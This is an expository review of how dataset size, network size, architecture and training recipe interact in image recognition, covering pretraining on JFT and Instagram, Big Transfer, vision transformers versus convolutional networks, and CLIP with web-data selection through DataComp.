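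Training length is less of a problem here than in the JFT experiment. The dataset grew a thousandfold, but the number of images processed grew only about 23 times, from 300 million to 7 billion. Every network followed the same schedule on a given dataset, so the larger networks' steeper slopes didn't come from extra passes, though each pass required more arithmetic. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since pretraining on two different random samples of a billion photographs gave accuracies within 0.1 points of each other.

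The clearest sign of interaction appeared when they widened the network further:

| Weights in the network | ImageNet accuracy, trained on ImageNet only (%) | ImageNet accuracy, pretrained on 940 million Instagram photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 193 million | about 79.6 | 84.2 |
| 466 million | no meaningful gain | 85.1 |
| 829 million | no meaningful gain | 85.4 |

Quadrupling the network's size raised accuracy by 1.2 points when the training included the Instagram photographs, but by almost nothing when it didn't. Someone who had only ImageNet would have concluded that networks were already large enough.

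Bad labels reduced the networks' accuracy surprisingly little. Replacing a tenth of the hashtags with random ones lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing a quarter lowered it by about two.

But the features did not improve for every task. Pretraining on a billion Instagram photographs lowered the score for locating people's joints from 67.0% to 65.3%, whereas JFT-300M had raised Sun and colleagues' score on a similar task. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that predicting hashtags teaches a network to recognize what is in a picture, possibly at the expense of locating it.

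### Big Transfer

In *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues trained ResNets of five sizes on each of three datasets: the usual 1.28 million ImageNet images, the full ImageNet with 14.2 million, and JFT-300M. Larger networks helped little on the smallest dataset and much more on the other two. The smallest network, a standard-width ResNet-50, gained little from the larger datasets, and in some tests it did worse after training on JFT-300M than on the full ImageNet. Kolesnikov and colleagues remark that anyone who tested only this network might conclude that more data brings no benefit.

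For the largest network, a ResNet-152 with layers four times the usual width, the step from 1.28 to 14.2 million images helped on every test, but very unevenly:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | 1.28 million images | 14.2 million images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 81.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 categories) | 86.2 | 92.2 |
| Flower species | 89.9 | 99.3 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 94.0 | 94.5 |

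On COCO, with a slightly smaller network as the backbone, average precision rose from 41.7% to 43.2% with the full ImageNet and to 43.8% with JFT-300M. The first step multiplied the data by 11 and added 1.5 points, while the second multiplied it by 21 and added only 0.6. The logarithmic rule would have predicted a larger gain from the second step, so the rule seems to be an approximation that holds only over part of the range.

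Kolesnikov and colleagues also tested the effect of using more data without training for longer. The usual schedule of 90 passes through 1.28 million images processes roughly 100 million images. A network trained for the same number of steps on the full ImageNet did worse on the standard ImageNet test than one trained on the small dataset. The larger dataset gave better results only with three or ten times as much training. On JFT-300M, the error hardly seemed to change during eight GPU-weeks of training, and the progress became obvious only over eight GPU-months.

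This may help explain the puzzle that Sun and colleagues started from, which was that most researchers overlooked the full ImageNet even though it was public and more than ten times larger than the standard set. A group that tried it with an ordinary-sized network and an ordinary amount of training could easily have seen no improvement, or worse results, and gone back to the smaller set.

Big Transfer is also an imperfect test of data alone, because larger datasets need longer training. The networks made 90 passes through each of the two smaller datasets and 40 through JFT-300M, processing roughly 0.1, 1.3 and 12 billion images respectively, counting repeats. Networks trained on the largest dataset therefore processed about a hundred times as many images as those trained on the smallest. Within each dataset, though, every network made the same number of passes, so the finding that larger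 networks gained more is still informative.

### Where extra data did nothing for small networks

Two later studies found the same pattern in vision transformers. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) varied the size of the network and trained on up to 3 billion images. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (Singh, Gustafson and colleagues, 2022) again used images from Instagram, this time 3.6 billion. The table lists the cases where a small network gained little or nothing from more data.

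| Study | Change in data | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joulin and colleagues | From about 50 to 99 million Flickr photographs | AlexNet: word prediction levels off | No comparable test |
| Mahajan and colleagues | From ImageNet to about a billion Instagram photographs | 43 million weights: small or negative gain on COCO | 193 million weights: consistent gain |
| Kolesnikov and colleagues | From 14 to 300 million images | ResNet-50: sometimes worse | ResNet-152, four times as wide: clear gain |
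| Zhai and colleagues | Up to 3 billion images | Smallest transformer: same error whatever the dataset | Large transformer: ImageNet error stuck at 27% with 30 million images, 19% with more |
| Singh and colleagues | From 14 million ImageNet images to 3.6 billion from Instagram | 87 million weights: 79.8% to 79.9% on plant and animal species | 305 million weights: 81.7% to 84.2% |

The last row somewhat overstates the difference, because the larger network's second score comes from fine-tuning on bigger images. Whether a network counts as small also depends on the dataset. ResNet-50 has enough capacity to benefit from ImageNet, but not always enough for JFT-300M.

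One result from Zhai and colleagues doesn't fit the pattern that more images help mainly larger networks. When they replaced JFT-300M with a newer version of about 3 billion images and kept the amount of training the same, a small and a large transformer both improved by about one point. The improvement appeared before either network had finished one pass through JFT-300M, so repeated images can't have been the cause. The newer version also had more categories, and perhaps better images or labels, and such differences seem to help networks of any size.

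Networks that learn from images without labels also benefit more from extra images when the networks are larger. *The effectiveness of MAE pre-pretraining for billion-scale pretraining* (2023) reports that the advantage of training on 3 billion Instagram images instead of ImageNet grew with the size of the network. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), networks with 1 to 3 billion weights improved with size when trained on 2 billion web images, but not when trained on ImageNet.

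Most of these studies infer the interaction from a few separate comparisons. A more direct method is to fit a formula with a term for it:

score = a + b × D + c × N + β × D × N,

where D and N measure the size of the dataset and the network, usually as logarithms. Raising D by one adds b + β × N to the score, so if β is positive, a larger network gains more from the same increase in data. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) estimates an interaction of this kind for networks pretrained on brain scans. Averaged over 12 tasks, it was positive at every stage measured and larger at the end of training than halfway through. If photographs behave like brain scans in this respect, which is far from certain, then Sun and colleagues' unfinished training made the interaction look smaller than it really was.

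### Where transfer levels off

Even a large network with enough data and training may stop improving on the task a user cares about. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) collected results from more than 4,800 networks, mostly vision transformers and other recent designs, with a few hundred ResNets. Researchers had pretrained them on JFT-300M or the full ImageNet for various purposes. The paper compared each network's accuracy on the pretraining dataset with its accuracy on other tasks, usually with frozen features and 1 to 25 labelled examples per category.

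They described the relation with the formula

e_task = k × (e_pre)^α + e_min,

where e_pre is the error on the pretraining data, e_task is the error on the new task, and k, α and e_min are constants fitted for each task. The last of these, e_min, is the error that would remain if the network became perfect at its pretraining task. Take invented values of k = 1, α = 2 and e_min = 0.2. Cutting the pretraining error from 60% to 50% would lower the task error from 56% to 45%, but cutting it from 30% to 20% would lower it only from 29% to 24%. It could never fall below 20%.

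For most tasks, the fitted e_min was well above zero. Ambiguous labels in the tasks can't fully explain this, because e_min changed with the pretraining dataset and the number of labelled examples. Performance on some tasks, such as recognising tissue types in bowel cancer slides and classifying land use from aerial photographs, had already levelled off within the range of networks studied. On others, such as identifying car models, it flattened only gradually.

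Abnar and colleagues then trained vision transformers of four sizes themselves, on between 2% and 100% of JFT-300M and for 7, 14 or 21 passes. Enlarging the network had the strongest effect, but for any given new task, plotting accuracy against pretraining accuracy put all the results on roughly the same curve. Two networks with equal pretraining accuracy transferred about equally well, whether they had reached it through size, data or longer training. Where a task's curve is flat, no combination of the three helps much, and even if they interact strongly on the pretraining task, the interaction may not show up on the new one.

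The cause may be that more pretraining mainly refines the network's later, more specialised features, which are of little use for images unlike those in the pretraining set. On the tissue slides, features from the fifth or sixth layer worked better than those from near the end, but on ImageNet, which resembles JFT-300M, later layers were always better.

Kornblith and colleagues had found a nearly linear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and performance on other tasks. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show the bend. The bend isn't inevitable, because changing how a network is trained can move it off the curve. For example, penalising large weights in the final layer more heavily during pretraining made some networks worse at the pretraining task but better at others.

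A similar flattening appears when networks are judged by how closely their features match recordings of brain activity in people and animals looking at pictures. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) finds that the match improves with more pretraining images and more compute, then levels off. Adding weights helps less and stops helping sooner. The choice of architecture family matters a lot when data and compute are scarce, but less as both grow. Part of the reason may be that all the networks are approaching the same ceiling.

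## Vision transformers and convolutional networks on equal data

Convolution builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that patterns recur across an image. A network with enough training images might learn this without convolution, so convolution should help most when images are scarce. If so, the best architecture would depend on the size of the dataset. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* with the vision transformer (ViT), which uses almost no convolution.

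### From patches to attention

The transformer was already the standard architecture for language, where it reads a sequence of words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues changed it as little as possible and gave it a sequence of image patches instead. For a colour photograph of 224×224 pixels, the arithmetic is:

- 224 / 16 = 14, so the photograph yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels.
- Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values.
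- A single learned matrix, the same for every patch, turns these values into a vector, which also has 768 numbers in the Base version of the network.
- The network adds a learned vector for each patch's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. That makes 197 vectors.

The vectors then exchange information through attention. From each one, the network computes a query, a key and a value. To update patch i, it compares the patch's query with the key of every patch j:

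score_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where d is the length of a query. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the result for patch i is the weighted sum of all the values. Suppose there are three patches, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 and values of 10, 20 and 30. The weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result is about 14.2.

The Base network has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of queries, keys and values, known as heads. Each head compares all 197 × 197 = 38,809 pairs of vectors, so the network computes about 5.6 million attention weights per photograph. After each round of attention, a small fully connected network processes every vector separately. The classifier uses only the class token's final vector.

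Attention computes new weights for each image and can link opposite corners in the first layer, whereas a convolutional kernel applies the same weights to every image and covers only a small neighbourhood. The position vectors start out random, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. After training, nearby patches have similar position vectors, and some heads in the early layers attend only to close neighbours, much as a convolution would. Removing the position vectors leaves the network with only a "bag of patches", but this reduced its accuracy in a test with frozen features only from 64.2% to 61.4%.

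### Where transformers overtook ResNets

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained the same transformers on three datasets and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The last row shows the largest ResNet from *Big Transfer*.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Weights | Pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images) | ImageNet-21k (14 million) | JFT-300M (303 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 77.9 | 84.0 | 84.2 |
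| ViT-Large | 307 million | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.1 |
| ViT-Huge | 632 million | no figure | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| ResNet-152, four times as wide | 937 million | 81.3 | 85.4 | 87.5 |

ViT-Large gained 10.6 points from the smallest dataset to the largest, while the ResNet gained 6.2. The benefit of more data appears to depend strongly on architecture, but the transformer's size mattered as well, since ViT-Base also gained only 6.2 points. Training the ResNet on JFT-300M also took much more compute, at 9,900 core-days on Google's TPU chips, compared with 680 for ViT-Large and 2,500 for ViT-Huge.

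In a second experiment, Dosovitskiy and colleagues narrowed the crossover to between 9 and 90 million training images. They trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M with 9, 30 and 90 million images and on the full set, then tested the frozen features. A small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50, which runs at about the same speed, when both were trained on 9 million images, but it did better with 90 million or more. A larger transformer and a larger ResNet showed the same pattern.

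On the full dataset, transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy. Hybrids, which pass the image through a ResNet before the transformer, did best at small compute budgets. Their advantage disappeared at the largest budgets, where a hybrid and a pure transformer both scored 87.1%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

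Two choices weaken this conclusion. The experiments used no extra regularization on the smaller subsets, to compare only the architectures, but this handicaps whichever network overfits more. The convolutional networks were also lightly modified versions of a 2015 design.

### Training transformers on ImageNet alone

JFT-300M is private, and few laboratories could have afforded to train on it anyway. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a thesis on efficient architectures, notes that if vision transformers had really needed so much data, laboratories without large computers could have contributed far less.

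Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, showed that vision transformers need much less data than it seemed. They trained the unchanged ViT-Base architecture on ImageNet alone and called the result DeiT. Training took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Accuracy on images 384 pixels wide rose from 77.9% to 83.1%. The table shows how DeiT's accuracy at 224 pixels depended on the training recipe.

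| Training recipe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.8 |
| Without random distortions such as rotation and recolouring | 79.6 |
| Without repeated altered copies of the same image | 76.5 |
| Without blending pairs of images | 75.8 |
| With the optimizer usual for ResNets | 74.5 |
| With dropout added | 81.3 |

Touvron and colleagues did not retune the other settings for each row, so the table may exaggerate some effects. Still, it is striking that dropout, which AlexNet needed, now slightly hurt performance.

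The features also improved. When fine-tuned to classify flower species, the original ImageNet-trained ViT-Base scored 89.5% and DeiT scored 98.5%. Pretraining on JFT-300M had given 99.6%.

Convolution still had a small advantage on ImageNet. Touvron and colleagues also trained RegNetY, a convolutional network about the size of DeiT, on the same images with the same augmentation. It scored 82.9%, and DeiT scored 81.8%.

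They then used this network as a teacher for distillation, in which a student network learns to match both the teacher's predictions and the true labels. The distilled transformer reached 85.2% after 1,000 passes through ImageNet, one percentage point better than the original ViT-Base pretrained on JFT-300M. Convolutional teachers worked best. One with 80.0% accuracy produced a student with 82.7%, while a transformer teacher with 81.8% produced a student with 81.9%. Touvron and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of convolution's inductive bias. If so, distillation shows that a transformer can get this bias from a teacher, not that it can do without it. But most of DeiT's improvement came before distillation was added.

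In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained transformers with 28 combinations of augmentation and regularization. They found that a good combination helped about as much as ten times more images, but it didn't save compute. When they trained on the full ImageNet for only 30 passes, augmentation and regularization hurt all but the largest networks. With 300 passes, augmentation helped more of the networks.

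They also found that a good training recipe could not replace every benefit of more data. With the same compute, networks pretrained on 13 million images transferred clearly better to 19 other tasks than networks pretrained on 1.3 million, even where their ImageNet scores barely differed.

The original finding that ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base when trained on ImageNet alone also depended on the training recipe. That result had suggested that larger transformers needed more data. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) lists scores for the same plain networks under several recipes. ViT-Large ranges from 74.0% to 84.0%, and with the best recipe it beats ViT-Base by 1.3 points.

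Some of the ViT's creators later agreed that its first ImageNet results were misleading. In *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022) call those results "an afterthought" and report that standard augmentation and a few small changes improve them dramatically. In *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021) used an optimizer that favours regions where small changes to the weights hardly alter the error. With it, transformers trained on ImageNet alone beat ResNets of similar size.

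### Bringing the convolutional network up to date

The ResNets in these comparisons were also out of date. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) modified a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble a Swin transformer, while keeping convolution throughout and the number of operations roughly constant. Swin is a popular vision transformer variant that restricts attention to small windows, which reintroduces some of convolution's locality.

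| Step | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 76.1 |
| Transformer-style training recipe | 78.8 |
| Layers redistributed between stages | 79.4 |
| First layer cuts the image into patches | 79.5 |
| Separate kernel for each channel, wider network | 80.5 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle, then 7×7 kernels | 80.6 |
| Fewer non-linear functions | 81.3 |
| Fewer and different normalization layers | 81.5 |
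| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0 |
| Swin transformer of the same size | 81.3 |

The new recipe alone closed more than half of the 5.2-point gap between ResNet-50 and Swin. The remaining steps had all appeared in earlier work on convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them. Liu and colleagues call the result ConvNeXt.

They also pretrained larger ConvNeXts on the full ImageNet and compared them with the scores that Swin's developers had obtained on the same two datasets. Together the scores fill all four cells of the comparison between architecture and data:

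| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 1.2 million images | Pretrained on 14 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 85.8 |

The extra images added 1.7 points to the transformer and 2.0 to the convolutional network, so the transformer did not benefit more. But Swin limits attention to local windows, which makes this a weak test of how much a transformer without built-in locality would gain. Liu and colleagues also built ConvNeXts with the ViT's uniform layout. Trained on ImageNet alone, these scored within 0.2 points of plain transformers at all three sizes.

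Most researchers still expected transformers to win on very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023) pretrained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on a version of JFT with 4 billion images. They compared the results with published scores for transformers pretrained on 3 billion images.

| Network | Pretraining (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
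|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | 280,000 | 90.45 |

The data weren't quite equal, and the core-hours for the transformers are estimates. Smith and colleagues note that NFNets suit this generation of chips particularly well. On the previous generation, the NFNet would probably have needed slightly more time than the first two transformers. Even with these caveats, transformers have no clear lead, at least on ImageNet, the only task the comparison covers. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" network, meaning one that is expressive enough and lets gradients pass through stably.

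In 2021, an NFNet pretrained on JFT-300M scored 89.2% on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the best ViT-Huge result. The NFNet was smaller and took somewhat less time to train.

### Networks with even fewer assumptions

Both figures appear in a table in *MLP-Mixer* by Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), who removed attention as well. Their network, Mixer, also cuts the image into patches, then alternates between two small fully connected networks. One works on each patch separately, and the other combines the same feature across all patches. Unlike attention weights, Mixer's weights for combining patches are fixed after training.

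| ImageNet accuracy at 224 pixels (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixer-Large | 71.8 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| ViT-Large | 76.1 | 84.5 | 85.6 |

The gap shrank from more than 4 points to less than 1 as the dataset grew. Tolstikhin and colleagues also ran a better-controlled test on subsets of JFT-300M. They trained every network for the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain any differences in the results. The networks made 233 passes through the smallest subset, with about 9 million images, and 7 through the full set. Mixer overfitted badly on the smallest subset, and a large ResNet overfitted less. As the dataset grew, the ResNet levelled off while Mixer kept improving.

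Scrambling an image's pixels shows how much a network relies on their arrangement. When Tolstikhin and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random order, for both training and testing, the ResNet's accuracy fell by about 75% and Mixer's by about 45%. Mixer still loses accuracy because its design groups neighboring pixels into patches, and scrambling separates those pixels.

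A plain multilayer perceptron (MLP), made only of fully connected layers, lacks even that built-in assumption. It takes the whole image as one list of numbers, and reordering the list in the same way for every image makes no difference to it. In principle it could learn convolution, since a convolution is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) tested how much such a network improves with more training data.

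| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no pretraining | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| Same MLP, pretrained on 12 million images | 91.5 | 76.4 | 38.7 |
| ResNet-18, no pretraining | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the pretrained MLP roughly matched a small ResNet trained on only 50,000 images, but the MLP needed 240 times as many. On ImageNet, the MLP still did much worse, partly because Bachmann and colleagues shrank the images to 64×64 pixels for the MLP but not for the ResNet.

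As training compute C increased, the best number of weights for an MLP grew as C^0.35 and the best number of training images as C^0.65. With ten times the compute, an MLP should therefore have 2.2 times as many weights and train on 4.5 times as many images. Earlier work on language transformers had found that model size and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of 3.2 for the same increase in compute. An architecture with weaker assumptions seems to need a larger share of its compute devoted to data.

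### Did data or the recipe cause the crossover?

Dosovitskiy and colleagues explained the crossover by saying that large datasets replace built-in assumptions. The replies suggest another explanation: researchers had not yet learned to train transformers on small datasets, and on large datasets they had compared them with outdated convolutional networks.

In the original experiments, moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k raised ViT-Base's score by 6.1 points. With better training recipes on both datasets, the gain was only 2.3 points, from the 83.1% that Touvron and colleagues reached with ImageNet to the 85.4% that Liu and colleagues list for the same network with ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt-B gained 1.7 points from the same move. These scores come from different groups, so the comparison is rough, and the 0.6-point difference between the last two gains means little. But most of the transformer's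 original dependence on data seems to have come from its training recipe.

The first explanation still has some merit, because the better recipes supply assumptions of their own. Random crops, for instance, teach a network that an object is the same wherever it appears, an assumption that convolution builds in. Bachmann and colleagues describe augmentation as an indirect inductive bias. Their MLP scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10 with pretraining on 12 million images but no augmentation, and 75.4% with augmentation but no pretraining.

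Networks with weaker assumptions gain more from data, most clearly in the Mixer and MLP experiments. However, the crossover range of 9 to 90 million images applies to one training recipe and one generation of networks. With modern training, convolutional networks and transformers are nearly equal at every dataset size that researchers have tested carefully, and there may no longer be a crossover.

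### Comparisons and practice in 2025 and 2026

Convolutional networks still tend to do better on small specialised datasets. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares two backbones of nearly equal size in the same detector for aerial images. The convolutional backbone scored 11 points higher in average precision on one dataset, but the gap was smaller on a larger dataset. *InGuard* (2026) describes a detector that finds unsafe content from an image generator's internal data. In its tests, the convolutional network ConvNeXt beat ViT at every training size from 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Distillation removed most of the gap, adding 5 to 6 points to the transformers and only about 1 to ConvNeXt.

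In 2020, convolutional networks outperformed vision transformers when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but at least one later comparison reverses that order. *ViT-5* (2026) introduces a transformer with updated components that scores 86.0%, against 85.5% for the best convolutional network in its comparison. ConvNeXt-L had already reached 85.5% in 2022, and Smith and colleagues cite 86.8% for an NFNet trained without extra data, so it is too early to declare a winner.

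*Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) summarises a large controlled comparison by Conwell and colleagues from 2024. Convolutional networks and transformers trained under matched conditions also predicted activity in the human visual system about equally well. The training images and task affected the predictions more than the architecture did.

Most leading general-purpose backbones are now transformers. *Beyond Resolution* (2026) tests several networks on finding a particular object in a collection of images. Those trained without labels (DINOv2 and DINOv3) or on images with text (CLIP and SigLIP 2) are all vision transformers, while ConvNeXt and ResNet-50, which are convolutional, were trained on labelled images. According to *DPNeXt* (2026), recent perception systems increasingly rely on such backbones, notably the DINO series. *DINOv3* (2025) reports competitive or record results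 in detection, segmentation, depth estimation and 3D reconstruction with DINOv3 as the backbone.

Smith and colleagues point to a practical advantage of transformers: similar components can handle both images and text. The preference for transformers therefore doesn't prove that they are better at vision. Convolutional networks remain common where objects are small or computing power is limited. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) calls them a strong and widely used baseline for finding small defects in products.

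The DINOv3 family includes ConvNeXts. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) reports that they have at most 198 million weights, are meant to run on users' own devices, and were trained by distillation from a transformer with 7 billion weights. In 2020, by contrast, the best teacher for a transformer was a convolutional network. In *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026), the largest DINOv3 ConvNeXt was better at detecting changes between satellite images than a DINOv3 transformer with more than four times as many weights, scoring 0.852 against 0.833.

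## Web images, data selection and learning without labels

The gains from switching from ImageNet to JFT-300M or Instagram photographs could have come from the number of images or from what the images showed. In 2021, researchers began to separate these effects by training the same network on different selections of web images. Some also changed the training objective, the task that defines a network's error, and this had its own effect on the results.

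### Learning from captions

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) learns from images and the text that accompanies them online. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. The researchers selected pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones.

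CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder, which can be a ResNet or a vision transformer, turns each photograph into a vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of N pairs and compute all 2N vectors, scaled to length 1.
2. Take the dot product of every image vector with every text vector and multiply it by a learned constant. This gives N × N scores, and a high s_ij means that image i and caption j match well.
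3. For each image, turn its N scores into probabilities with softmax, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the true caption. Do the same for each caption across the N images.
4. Average the 2N results to get the loss, and adjust both networks by backpropagation to lower it.

As a formula:

L = −1/(2N) × Σᵢ [log(exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij)) + log(exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ji))].

Take a batch of two pairs with invented scores:

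| | Dog caption | Boat caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 3 | 1 |
| Boat photograph | 0 | 2 |

Given either photograph, the model assigns the true caption a probability of 0.88. Given the dog caption, it assigns the true photograph 0.95, but given the boat caption, it assigns the true photograph only 0.73, because the boat caption also matches the dog photograph fairly well. The four negative logarithms are 0.13, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31, and the loss is their average, about 0.15. The boat caption contributes the largest term, so training mostly pushes it away from the dog photograph. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each photograph had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

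Once trained, CLIP needs no fixed list of categories. To classify an image, it computes vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase whose vector is most similar to the image's. With this "zero-shot" method, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's training images.

Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. A network that predicted only which words occur in the caption, as Joulin and colleagues had done with Flickr photographs, reached the same ImageNet accuracy about three times faster. Training the network to match whole captions to images was another four times faster. The images and captions stayed the same, so changing the objective alone made training roughly 12 times more efficient by this measure.

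### Where CLIP's robustness came from

Networks usually lose accuracy when the test photographs come from a new source. On ImageNetV2, a second test set built to imitate the original ImageNet test set, networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points, while CLIP lost about 6.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, looked for the cause. More accurate networks tend to do better on both test sets, so they used a measure that allows for this, called effective robustness:

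ρ = a₂ − β(a₁),

where a₁ is a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a₂ is its accuracy on the new test, and β(a₁) is the accuracy on the new test that one would expect from an ImageNet-trained network with the same a₁. If such networks score 75% on ImageNet and 63% on the new test, and CLIP scores 75% and 69%, then CLIP's effective robustness is 6 points.

They considered five possible causes:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
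|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier studies trained networks on random subsets | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | Same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with their original Flickr captions or with category labels | No difference in effective robustness |
| Wording of the phrases used for classification | Over 100 experiments with different wordings | No real gain |
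| Contrastive objective | Several contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet without text | Little or no effective robustness |
| Source of the images | 15 million Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Higher effective robustness |

In the last test, one network learned from the Flickr photographs and their captions, as CLIP does. Another learned from the photographs alone and then from 1.7 million category labels that a program assigned by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. The first network scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the tests from other sources, while the second scored 35.7% and averaged 18.8%. The second network was about as robust as the first, though its training made hardly any use of language.

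Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images were more diverse. They make a strong case that captions matter mainly because they make varied images easy to collect. Their evidence for diversity itself is weaker, since they never measured it or varied it step by step. They compared ImageNet with a different source, and the two could differ in other relevant ways. Their networks were also far less accurate than OpenAI's.

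### Two datasets, two scaling curves

OpenAI kept its 400 million pairs private. LAION, an open research group, collected two public sets, one with 400 million pairs and another, LAION-2B, with 2.3 billion English pairs. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's architectures on these sets with a similar recipe. They fitted the formula E = β × C^α, where E is the error and C is the training compute. A more negative α means the error falls faster as compute grows.

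| α, and fall in error with ten times the compute | OpenAI's pairs | LAION's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.16 (31%) | −0.11 (22%) |
| Variants of ImageNet from other sources | −0.24 (42%) | −0.13 (26%) |
| Finding the photograph for a caption, COCO | −0.05 (11%) | −0.08 (17%) |
| Finding the photograph for a caption, Flickr30K | −0.10 (21%) | −0.19 (35%) |

Networks trained on OpenAI's pairs improved faster at classification, while those trained on LAION's improved faster at retrieval. Cherti and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from how each group chose its pairs. OpenAI's search terms included the categories of WordNet, which is also the source of ImageNet's categories. LAION kept pairs that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scored as good matches, which may help with retrieval because it also tests matching. This explanation is plausible, but the OpenAI results come from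 only three networks.

Cherti and colleagues also found that the benefits of extra pairs and longer training depended on each other. Increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs didn't help two smaller networks, or even hurt them, when training processed 3 or 13 billion pairs in total, counting repeats. It clearly helped them when training processed 34 billion. For a larger network, going from 13 to 34 billion brought almost no improvement when training on the smaller dataset but a clear improvement when training on the larger one.

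### Choosing from 12.8 billion pairs

Most machine learning contests fix the dataset, and entrants compete to build the best model. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) instead fixed the network, the training code and the compute, and let entrants choose the training set from a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs gathered from the public web. At the largest scale, training always processed 12.8 billion pairs, so a smaller set was repeated more times.

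The table shows their results and earlier ones for the same architecture, a large vision transformer, with about the same amount of training.

| Training set | Pairs | Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, unfiltered | 12.8 billion | 72.3 |
| LAION-400M | 0.4 billion | 72.8 |
| LAION-2B | 2.3 billion | 73.1 |
| OpenAI's pairs | 0.4 billion | 75.5 |
| Pool, the 30% with the best-matching captions | 3.8 billion | 76.4 |
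| Pool, best-matching captions and images similar to ImageNet's | 1.4 billion | 79.2 |

Accuracy is almost unrelated to the number of pairs. LAION-2B is nearly six times the size of LAION-400M but added only 0.3 points, while discarding eight-ninths of the pool added 6.9. Random subsets never beat larger ones, and small ones did much worse, so the gain came from which pairs were kept, not from having fewer of them. Selection also saved a lot of compute, since a larger network trained on LAION-2B with nine times the compute reached only 78.5%.

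The best filter combined two steps. The first used OpenAI's CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image and kept the top 30%. The second sorted the images into 100,000 clusters and kept those closest to ImageNet's training photographs. Because this step favored images similar to ImageNet's, the ImageNet score overstates how much the filter helped in general. The average score across 38 tasks rose less than the ImageNet score, but still substantially, from 62.1% to 66.3%.

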